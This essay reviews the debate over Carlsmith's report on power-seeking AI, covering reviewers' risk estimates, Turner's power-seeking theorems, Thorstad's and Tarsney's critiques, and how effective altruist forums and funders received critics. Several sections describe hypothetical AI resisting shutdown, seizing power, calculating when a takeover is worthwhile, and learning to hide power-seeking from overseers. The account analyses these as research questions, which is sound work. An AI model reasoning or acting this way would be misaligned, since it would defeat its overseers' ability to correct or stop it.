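Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a small number. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 60% each give less than 5%. Even six probabilities picked at random between 10% and 90% would give 1.6% on average. Two reviewers raised this worry, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, but people find that hard to do. For example, if misaligned systems were already seizing power, safety efforts would already have failed badly, which is a reason to expect them to fail again.

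### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2021) collected the twelve reviews that reviewers let him publish, two of which he added in later years. An economist kept a thirteenth private. Three of the twelve reviewers came from the Oxford institutes: Garfinkel, Thorstad, and Christian Tarsney, Thorstad's colleague at GPI.

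| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Power-seeking | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
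| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
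| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged the steps of Carlsmith's argument into three and gave a 95% probability to the last, which extends to catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praised the report as clear and well reasoned but called its 5% estimate of the risk "much too low". Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

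The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest, although everybody had read the same report. The median of the twelve estimates is just under 3%, not far from Carlsmith's original figure, and Tarsney's estimate is closer still. Garfinkel's 0.4% falls within the range of 0.1% to 1% he gave on the forum in 2020. He reached it by being slightly more doubtful than Carlsmith at nearly every step. He thought it might be easy in practice to select for machines that don't seek power.

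Thorstad's estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and nearly all of the gap comes from two steps. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a 0.5% chance that power-seeking would scale to the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave 40% for each. With Carlsmith's figures for those two steps, Thorstad's total would have been 0.7%, though he thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that someone could build such powerful systems by 2070.

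Some reviewers also questioned whether losing power would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner thought the machines' values might differ only subtly from ours, and might even be better. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios people ought to have handed over power voluntarily. Both gave this last step of the argument a lower probability than Carlsmith did.

### How people might lose control

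In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that people would permanently lose power to them. Aschenbrenner made the second objection, about control, at length, and Carlsmith answered him point by point.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, compared a misaligned AI with China or Amazon, powerful agents whose aims differ from most people's but whom rivals and institutions keep in check. He expected a misaligned system to appear in a world full of other AI, including programs that defend against hacking. If it started to cause havoc, governments could block shipments of chips or bomb its data centres. He thought disaster required either an intelligence explosion or many systems that all deceived people for years.

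Carlsmith replied that people could lose all influence over the world even if no single machine took over. Much as Garfinkel had said of gorillas, he pointed out that rivalries among humans have given chimpanzees no say in their own future. In his example, many powerful systems each try to maximise clicks on a different website, and each is strong enough to hold the others in check. Competition among machines protects people only if they can keep up with the machines, using the tools they control.

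He thought people could keep up if they learned to align the most advanced systems. Otherwise, he thought measures such as cyber-defence software would be a temporary fix at best. He also explained that many systems could fail together without conspiring, because if nobody knows how to align such a system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. He did not expect a frightening accident to prevent disaster, because the machine involved would have to be dangerous enough to provoke a worldwide halt but too weak to succeed in seizing power.

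The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the idea that rivalry among AIs is enough. But it leaves out an advantage people have, since chimpanzees didn't design human beings, test them, or decide which ones to copy. Whether people can use that advantage depends on how well they can detect bad goals, which brings the argument back to the third step. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the loss of control would be permanent, which was one of Thorstad's main doubts.

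Carlsmith later conceded to critics of that step that the report's discussion of alignment was "more of a catalog of challenges" than a direct argument that AI would be misaligned. He wrote that showing machines will seek power requires considering together how hard it is to control their objectives, abilities and circumstances.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* examines when it would be rational for an AI to attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to plan towards goals, have goals of a suitable kind, and have overall incentives that favour the attempt. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it can already achieve 0.9 by cooperating, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation gets it only 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough. So people can reduce the danger by making takeovers harder or cooperation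 more rewarding, even if they never perfect the AI's goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom argued that because power would help agents with many different goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
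- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose power permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even people who would rob a bank rarely want to rule the world. Carlsmith's argument needs the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit. He thinks most defenders have argued only that power would be useful to AI systems or that they would seek some of it.

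Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The idea behind the best-known proof is easiest to see in a small decision tree. Suppose that a machine can let its operators switch it off, or stay on and bring about one of three lasting outcomes:

- Shut down
- Stay on, then choose
  - outcome A
  - outcome B
  - outcome C

Suppose also that it values the four results at 10, 5, 2 and 1, but nobody knows which result has which value. It will shut down only if shutdown is worth 10, since otherwise the result worth 10 lies behind the second branch. Shutdown is worth 10 in six of the 24 possible assignments, so the machine stays on in the other 18, or 75%. With 99 outcomes behind the second branch, it would stay on 99% of the time.

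In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this reasoning to agents that collect rewards as they move from state to state. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and measured it by

Power of state *s* = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V**(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The average is over the different rewards the agent might care about. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

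In the small tree, the formula reduces to the average value of the best outcome within reach. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of ½, and the state with three outcomes ahead of it has a power of ¾.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if any given rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the first state as favour the second. They also proved that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal if the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Shutdown leaves a machine with a single future, because a machine that is off stays off.

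They then went beyond the proof, writing that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that the agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner later acknowledged that the original results covered only agents that choose optimally. He extended them to many other ways of choosing, as long as a small change to the system could redirect it towards different outcomes. One forum reader who had studied the paper closely complained that its authors hadn't properly explained its limits. The reader said the theorems generally fail in environments where chance plays a part, and don't apply where the agent can undo an action.

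### Five challenges to the theorems

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs. He challenges the use people make of them.

He calls one problem premise shifting, where a theorem about avoiding shutdown or keeping options open is treated as if it were about disempowering humanity. Turner's agents seek power in the sense that they try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would do that too. Avoiding shutdown matters to Carlsmith's argument because it answers the objection that people could switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that a machine would try to take over.

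Another problem is designer neutrality, which means assuming almost nothing about the people who build the machine. Thorstad's main example is an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which the universe is made up of regions full of bits. The agent can destroy a useful bit in one region to get the energy to create one in another. If it gives the region where humans live a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 2, it gains by destroying bits in the human region to create them in the other. Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a weight of 10, and the agent would then destroy bits in the other regions to create them in the human one.

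A large weight on the human region does no good if the agent values the wrong thing there. The agent would fill our region with the bits it values, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares had warned that people's preferences about their surroundings are complicated and probably quite different from the agent's. But Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this difference in preferences, and their warning mostly depends on it.

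Thorstad also asks whether a threat is durable, meaning that engineers couldn't easily remove it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If 99 such states replaced shutdown in the small tree, a machine with randomly assigned values would choose Dreamland 97% of the time. If defenders of the theorem accept this, they have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they reply that a clever machine would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, they admit that the number of states behind a branch is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the count that made shutdown look unlikely.

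Thorstad objects that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand reasons against doing so, which he calls the wise fool problem. Most of the theorems represent the agent as a maximiser of rewards, and psychologists don't think such a model captures human thought. He also objects that the agents are amoral. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks defenders need to argue that a superintelligence would not understand that disempowering humanity is wrong, or would understand and not care.

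These last two challenges largely overlap, and neither is very reassuring if a machine could understand morality without caring about it. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue for this possibility, but he objects that the theorems simply assume it.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also objects to arguments that count the ways an agent's values could be shuffled. Suppose someone sees an old lady at a crossing and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to rearrange those values make helping her the best choice, but it doesn't follow that the person was lucky to turn out decent. Garfinkel had made a similar point with aeroplane windows, and Thorstad adds that a machine with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training would not end up with reshuffled values by accident.

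This is a strong objection to predicting a machine's behaviour from the theorems alone, but it assumes that training resembles a tolerable human upbringing. Turner's later work suggests that a better question is how small a change in training would redirect a harmless system towards harmful outcomes, which can't be worked out from either the theorems or Thorstad's example.

### Which goals really converge

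The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what one could predict about a superintelligent agent while knowing almost nothing about its desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow found only that such an agent would tend to preserve its options, keep its present goals, and leave less of the future to chance. These tendencies overlap with the goals on Bostrom's list, but they don't include seeking power over others. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

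This verdict is mixed because an agent that protects its goals and leaves little to chance could still be hard to control. It also assumes we don't know what the agent will want. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow treats desires as random, whereas real systems will get theirs from particular designers, data and training methods. That objection applies equally to people who use random goals to argue that AI is dangerous.

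In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even run some risk to get it. The same reasoning supports the claim that survival is useful, because an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened if it had died.

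Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options and still predict what such agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, with the other nine at 8.3% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the first position. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest will prefer the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Nobody can say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

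The difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Almost any agent would prefer to have such power, unless it expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. In a world where many strong parties check one another, as they do now, we could infer much less about how AI systems will behave from the usefulness of power.

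Tarsney's result therefore makes the theory more predictive in the world Bostrom described, where one machine gets far ahead of everyone else, than in a world of closely matched AI systems, which Carlsmith's report allows for. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that he thought one actor could plausibly become dominant even without an intelligence explosion, because advanced AI might turn a realistic lead into a decisive one. Those who agree with him have more reason to worry about convergence than those who expect AI systems to stay closely matched.

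Tarsney also notes that one agent can have power without leaving others with less. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept whatever any one of them suggested, each has complete control over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to defer are more likely to disempower one another. He doesn't claim that machines will have random goals, and says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

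### Misalignment small and large

Thorstad's 2026 paper also considers a more informal argument for catastrophe, that people will deploy misaligned AI and that misaligned AI will seize power. He thinks the meaning of "misaligned" changes between the two steps. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires a system that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that wants something else so much that it would disempower humanity to get it.

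Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, has imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says was far from the best available, whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad grants that AI systems have learned the wrong goals in simpler settings. For example, one trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore chests. But he thinks broad training makes such errors less likely, and that no known case comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

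The conversation with GPT-4o shows that a model can give the right answer to a question about tumours, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the means to act and got better results by cheating. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could make matters worse. If power-seeking often leads to results that people reward, punishing the power-seeking they notice could teach a system to seek power discreetly. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models took the most power-seeking actions when researchers had tuned them to maximise their scores in games.

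Thorstad accepts that bad goals may be hard to detect, but that makes both very low and very high probabilities hard to defend. His papers give good reasons to think the arguments for catastrophe are incomplete. But to justify the 0.1% probability he gave Carlsmith's third step in 2021, he would also need positive evidence that engineers can build aligned systems about as easily as dangerous ones that look safe.

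## How EA Forum readers received the critiques

In December 2022, while still at GPI, Thorstad started Ineffective Altruism, a blog that used academic research to criticise views and practices in effective altruism. He told readers of the EA Forum that he wasn't making fun of the movement or trying to destroy it. The first posts argued that Ord had overestimated the danger from climate change, and they relied heavily on a report by John Halstead, another effective altruist. One early reader thought that Thorstad was mostly repeating what the movement already believed, and suggested a more earnest title for the blog.

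Thorstad soon renamed his blog Reflective Altruism. In *Blog update* (2023) he wrote that the old name "hit much harder than I had intended" and had given people the wrong idea of how serious the blog was.

*Blog update* (2024) lists the thirteen series of posts he had written by the end of 2024. Several present his papers in shorter form, including nine posts on the time of perils, six on the singularity hypothesis and five on errors in estimates of the value of reducing risk. The longest series, on exaggerated risks, has an introduction, four posts on climate change, three on Carlsmith's report and nine on biological risk. Other series go well beyond his papers, covering the motives of billionaire donors and how much influence a democracy should allow them, surveillance and other harms that efforts to prevent catastrophe might do, and race science in and around the movement. A fairly small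 share of the posts is about AI because he didn't want to give it as much attention as effective altruists had.

Thorstad said most of his readers were effective altruists, often very engaged ones. He had feared his posts were too difficult, but found the lighter ones attracted fewer visits. When a reader asked why he didn't copy everything to the EA Forum, he replied that he wasn't an effective altruist and needed to keep some distance from the people he wrote about, but was happy for others to copy his posts. So forum readers have voted on only a small part of his work, much of it chosen by other people.

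### Points and a prize

A post's score on the forum is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The table gives the scores of posts by Thorstad or about his work.

| Post | Date | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad's adaptation of his time of perils paper | August 2022 | 177 |
| First update on the blog | May 2023 | 165 |
| Link to a podcast interview with Thorstad | June 2023 | 38 |
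| Blog post on Ord's estimate of biological risk, copied by a reader | December 2023 | 57 |
| Harris's summary of the singularity paper | May 2024 | 47 |
| Second update on the blog | December 2024 | 98 |
| Thorstad's praise of how the movement treats criticism | 2026 | 62 |

Thorstad's time of perils post did very well on the EA Forum. Among the eleven posts on the forum's topic page for the subject, it ranked third in points and second in comments, with 67 comments. The median post had 78 points. MacAskill's 2019 post on the most influential time in history had 204 points and 147 comments, though the forum was probably smaller then. Rendall's critique of Thorstad got 40 points and ten comments, so readers weren't simply rewarding whoever defended the movement's usual view.

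Thorstad's criticism on biological risk received 57 points, fewer than some other writers' doubts about catastrophe. The forum's page on *Biorisk skepticism* also lists a post with 108 points about a RAND study, which found that the language models of the time didn't make bioterrorist attacks more viable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's post in favour of exploring "nagging doubts" about existential risk had 90.

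Apart from the time of perils post, updates about the blog scored much higher than posts setting out its arguments. Readers may like having a good critic around more than working through the criticism. But updates are also easier to read than summaries of philosophy papers, and timing and presentation matter. GPI's post of the opening of the time of perils paper got 32 points, less than a fifth as many as Thorstad's adaptation. A reader complained there that four of the institute's posts were on the forum's front page at once.

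The scores therefore show that many readers thought Thorstad worth reading and that forum users didn't bury his posts, but they don't show how many readers agreed with him. People are supposed to upvote what they want others to see, whether or not it persuades them, so a post with 177 points might have changed nobody's mind. The scores also don't show whether the people who decide where money goes were among the voters.

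Thorstad's time of perils post also won a prize in the forum's 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. The contest attracted 341 entries and paid $120,000 to 31 of them. The post received one of twenty honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each. The judges liked its concrete model of the value of the future, but thought it said too little about whether the model's assumptions were reasonable. They thought the top comment addressed this point so well that they gave its writer $1,000 too, although nobody had entered it in the contest.

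The judges warned that only two people had scored some of the honourable mentions, so the prize wasn't a strong endorsement. They gave a much larger prize, $20,000, to another critic of the movement's thinking about AI, Jennifer Lin, for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which many effective altruists used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Lin questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 could be scaled up to general intelligence.

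### Rebuttals

Commenters on the time of perils post mostly discussed its substance, and both sides conceded some points. Thorstad promised that the published paper would acknowledge anyone whose comment materially changed it, and he offered them beer if the forum's rules allowed it. The discussion in Garfinkel's question thread two years earlier was similar.

Thorstad fared worse in the argument over biological risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. In the post copied to the forum, *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), Thorstad said he had already shown that most experts were deeply sceptical of that figure. A reader checked one of the earlier posts for evidence and found two papers with a total of seven authors, plus a panel of four experts convened by one of those authors. Thorstad thought the claim was uncontroversial.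 He asked a sympathetic commenter to say so more publicly because the second most upvoted comment, with 27 points, had criticised him for it.

A reader who called himself a big fan of Thorstad's work then said that the evidence didn't justify Thorstad's confidence, and that Thorstad often accuses effective altruists of the same overconfidence. Another reader mentioned a forecasting tournament in which specialists put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%. That is about a third of Ord's figure, though Ord also counted some catastrophes short of extinction. Many of the specialists had ties to effective altruism, so a more representative group might give a lower estimate. Even so, the critics were right that Thorstad hadn't shown what most experts think.

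### Praise, and complaints about scope

Nearly all the comments on the 2023 update were friendly. One reader, titotal, admired Thorstad's patience with a movement he found so flawed. Another said that everyone he had shown the blog to could tell it was better than its title suggested. A reader called mhendric contrasted the blog with a book of critical essays on effective altruism, parts of which had struck him as "a vicious twitter thread". He thought Thorstad engaged with the movement's ideas in good faith but was willing to be cutting.

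Some of this praise came with a change of view. Vasco Grilo, who copied the biological risk post to the forum, said the series had helped him absorb the lesson that risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude. Another reader had long been sceptical of longtermist projects but could offer no specific objection beyond "a semi-incredulous stare" until he discovered the blog. Both reports are good evidence that Thorstad gave doubters better arguments, though there is less evidence that he converted firm believers.

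Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, was one reader who liked Thorstad's work but kept his own position. Commenting on the 2024 update, he wrote that the blog sometimes annoyed him because it didn't engage with the core claims of longtermism. On power-seeking, he thought Thorstad had addressed the early papers but not later ones, such as one arguing that natural selection among AI systems would favour dangerous ones. After Thorstad replied, Hallgren conceded that the field hadn't defined the danger clearly enough. But he said transformative AI would come only once, so it might still make sense to spend money on "relatively shaky foundations".

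The essayist Michael Nielsen, a runner-up in the 2022 contest, used the term "EA judo" for a more general version of this move, in which effective altruists accept a criticism and then say that the critic has only helped to improve effective altruism. Such a response isn't always evasive. Hallgren made an argument about how to act under uncertainty, and Garfinkel had reached a similar conclusion about funding AI safety. But effective altruists who respond this way can accept much of the criticism without changing their plans.

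As with the singularity paper, Thorstad mostly responds to arguments that have appeared in academic venues, and he told Hallgren that he would gain little professionally from answering the rest. He also wished that Oxford philosophers would write fewer forum posts and more papers. Focusing on academic work is sensible for a young academic, but forum readers do much of their thinking in posts and online reports, so the argument that persuades them most may be one he has decided not to answer.

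Hallgren suggested that the movement's main organisations might be more sympathetic if Thorstad wrote a post showing that he understood their arguments. In a comment on the 2023 update, another reader, Jason, proposed that donors pay for plain-language versions of technical criticism, and offered to contribute if enough others did.

Many forum readers thought Thorstad too dismissive, but he reported that journals most often rejected his papers because referees or editors considered the views he criticised too weak to be worth discussing. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* turned down his paper on power-seeking theorems partly out of concern that a rebuttal would make the theorems look like science. Thorstad also strengthened the language in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* because a referee asked him to. He told a forum reader that he leaves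 his own probabilities out of his papers because a referee would say that he hadn't justified them.

This helps explain why some forum readers found his papers evasive. Effective altruists are used to seeing a writer's probability for each claim, and when he concludes only that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive, they don't know how far to lower their own probabilities. They were quick to challenge him when he did offer a number, as the bet over his 1 in 100,000 showed.

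### The posts on race science

The angriest exchange was about Thorstad's series on "human biodiversity" rather than AI. He began the series in 2024, calling human biodiversity the latest version of modern race science and discussing its influence on effective altruism and neighbouring communities. One post, about Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, opened with an allegedly leaked email attributed to Alexander. Thorstad said he couldn't confirm the email was genuine, and that Alexander had declined to comment on it.

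Thorstad had closed comments on the series on his own site. When he mentioned the series in the 2024 update, a forum reader, justsaying, called his treatment of Alexander "both unfair and unethical". The reader thought that the case depended almost entirely on the email, that Thorstad had repeated his conclusions without the caveats, and that Alexander had resisted such ideas on his blog. The reader also thought the post damaged Thorstad's credibility on other subjects.

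That comment got 24 points, and Thorstad's reply got 35. He wrote that the email was one source among several and that he had included "enough disclaimers to make a tax lawyer blush". He also pointed out that he had credited Alexander with a well-known critique of the reactionary movement. Jason, whose comment got 36 points, defended Thorstad's handling of the email because Alexander had been free to deny or explain it. Thorstad's side had more support in this thread, but people who read an update on a blog are more likely than others to admire the blog.

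David Mathers, another commenter, mostly agreed with Thorstad about Alexander. He also objected to the idea that the post should affect anyone's opinion of Thorstad's philosophical papers, since readers could check their arguments for themselves. He is right about the arguments, but readers have to trust Thorstad more when he summarises what experts believe, as the dispute over biological risk had shown.

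Thorstad could be sharp too. In a later thread about Manifest, an annual forecasting conference, he answered a sceptical reader by listing the speakers from 2023 to 2026 whom he objected to, and added, "Surely you know this? You've been there."

### Acknowledged, then ignored

The most upvoted comment under the 2024 update, with 42 points, came from mhendric, who said the blog had changed his mind on "a handful of issues". He explained to readers outside philosophy that *Ethics*, which published one of Thorstad's papers, is the field's leading journal. He was disheartened that organisations such as Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had made no visible use of the work, which he felt was "briefly acknowledged, then simply ignored".

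His main example was *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He had expected longtermists to respond with new estimates that allowed for background risk, or at least to correct the old ones. He hadn't seen either, but said he might have missed them and asked readers for examples. Nobody in the thread offered any, and no one who replied identified themselves as staff of either organisation. The lack of examples is weak evidence about what the organisations discuss internally, but the request was specific and would have been easy to answer if such estimates existed.

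The critiques had seen some uptake elsewhere. In October 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities posted a study of the time of perils and what it means for prioritising existential risk, which got 86 points and 14 comments. Toby Tremlett, who plans the forum's themed debate weeks, asked Thorstad which beliefs the community examined too little. Thorstad suggested biological risk or the time of perils. Tremlett said he would be very interested in a debate week on biological risk, and added Thorstad's posts on the time of perils to his reading list.

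Others thought the neglect went beyond Thorstad. In the discussion of *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, a commenter wrote that the longtermist and AI safety communities "barely engage with criticism", even when well-qualified people write it. The commenter cited a pair of critical posts on deceptive AI by an experienced machine learning researcher, one of which had drawn at most two thoughtful replies. *Criticism is sanctified in EA* raises the opposite worry, arguing that answering critics can feel like important work when it isn't, and that even correct criticism may not be worth the distraction. This is a reasonable defence for a small charity with a project to run, but much less persuasive for an organisation that directs large sums based on the calculation a critic disputes.

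Thorstad gives the movement more credit than some of his admirers do. The fourth part of *Getting it right*, his series about what effective altruists do well, is about criticism. In it he drew on a theory from cognitive science that people reason mainly to defend what they or their group already believe. On this theory, a group of like-minded people tends to argue itself into more extreme and confident views, and needs open disagreement among its members to find its mistakes.

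He thought effective altruists did unusually well by this standard. He counted at least 115 forum posts that discussed his work, including several critical ones, and said that people at the movement's events invited him to speak, listened, and continued the discussion with him afterwards. Besides the 2022 contest, he mentioned a $225,000 contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views on AI, a podcast devoted entirely to criticism of the movement, and the money he had received from donors close to it. He added that MacAskill had publicly criticised a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence. He wrote that few groups do as much to encourage their critics, and that he didn't do half as much for his own critics.

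He accepted that many critics felt they could have been treated better. His examples are good evidence that effective altruists read and pay for criticism, which is rare enough to deserve the praise. But the theory he relied on also requires people to recognise better arguments and change their minds, and a count of posts and invitations doesn't measure that. By April 2026 the post had 62 points and one comment, a summary generated by the forum's software.

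## How funders, employers and senior figures treated the critics

Grants, jobs and invitations are better evidence of how the movement treated its critics than forum votes, because voting takes almost no effort. Garfinkel and Thorstad received all three. But Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticised the study of existential risk in 2021, said that senior colleagues had tried to stop their paper for fear of offending the same funders.

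### Garfinkel's interview and promotion

Garfinkel's doubts were awkward for 80,000 Hours, which had been advising people to go into AI. Its research director, Robert Wiblin, said that Garfinkel's 2018 talk had "created a stir", and 80,000 Hours then sent Lempel to Oxford to interview him at length. In an introduction that Lempel and colleagues published with the transcript, Wiblin welcomed scrutiny of arguments that people often repeated and seldom checked. The first quotation on the page is Garfinkel's worry that the movement was telling people to switch into AI even if they were already doing something good, which was partly a criticism of 80,000 Hours. In its notes on the episode, 80,000 Hours (2020) told listeners that he had probably examined the classic arguments as carefully as almost anyone in the world. It later rebroadcast the interview, and FHI put a copy on its own website.

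Giving Garfinkel three hours was less risky for 80,000 Hours than giving them to someone who thought its advice was wrong, because he still recommended the field. Wiblin stressed that Garfinkel thought AI was among the best things to work on, a point also emphasised in the notes. Wiblin then advertised the organisation's job board, which listed vacancies in AI among other areas. A listener could reasonably have concluded that even the sceptic approved of the career.

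After graduating from Yale in 2016, Garfinkel became a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and then joined FHI's programme on AI governance. According to Sandberg, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017. Some of that money went to the governance programme, and one stated purpose of the much larger grant that followed was to keep and attract the programme's staff. So Open Philanthropy was already funding Garfinkel's team when he gave his London talk, and he kept his job afterwards.

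The AI governance programme grew into the largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 the programme left Oxford to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, a leading organisation in the field that advises governments and AI companies. Ben Garfinkel had publicly questioned the arguments for AI risk, but by the time of Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), he was the centre's acting director.

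By then he had come to see the kind of danger in the classic argument as the most likely place to find the leverage he had asked for in 2018. He still doubted that people could do much to steer a technology that gave its users an advantage, or that international agreements could hold one off forever. But he told the hosts that accidents might be different, because an AI that got out of control would be a sudden catastrophe rather than a slow social change. Unlike Bostrom's, his account of how this might happen began with language models that people gradually trust with more important work.

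### The institute that employed Thorstad

Thorstad joined GPI in 2020 under its founding director, Hilary Greaves, who had defended strong longtermism with MacAskill. He spent much of the next three years writing against that view. He told Haimes that Greaves was "one of the absolute best philosophers alive".

Open Philanthropy paid for much of GPI's work. Its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018) describes the first grant. In 2020 it gave more so that GPI could hire early-career fellows in philosophy or economics who had no permanent post. Thorstad, who arrived that July with a new doctorate, fit this description, though the grant announcement doesn't identify the fellows to be paid. Open Philanthropy's published list of grants includes the amounts for later years.

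| Date of grant | Amount | What Thorstad was doing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Still a graduate student |
| 2020 | $3,298,715 | Joined GPI in July |
| 2021 | $3,333,997 | Gave a far lower estimate of AI risk than Carlsmith's |
| 2022 | $2,296,001 | Released his papers on the singularity and the time of perils |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Had started the blog Ineffective Altruism two months earlier |
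| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Had left GPI in August |

The grants come to about $17.6 million. The last one was really two grants, which Open Philanthropy made to cover GPI's operating costs. None of the grants was for criticism. GPI published a great deal of research, much of it friendly to longtermism, and a grant officer who disliked Thorstad's conclusions could have tolerated them because the institute as a whole did serious work. But the dates of the grants show that GPI didn't lose its main funder over his papers or his rudely named blog.

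The Global Priorities Institute's final list of publications includes five in which Thorstad criticises longtermism or the arguments for AI risk. It also includes work by others that is in tension with the movement's priorities, such as Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*. After leaving the institute, Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The book contains Greaves and MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism.

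Much of this is to be expected in a good philosophy department, where people routinely hire colleagues who disagree with them, but it is still more than many movements do. A junior researcher on a fixed-term contract depends heavily on senior colleagues for references and the next job. Greaves and the others could therefore have made his life difficult without sacking him, but the joint book suggests that they didn't.

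### Small grants and invitations

A few people in the movement also paid Thorstad for the criticism itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, funded his paper on the power-seeking theorems, and he thanked the fund in his 2024 update.

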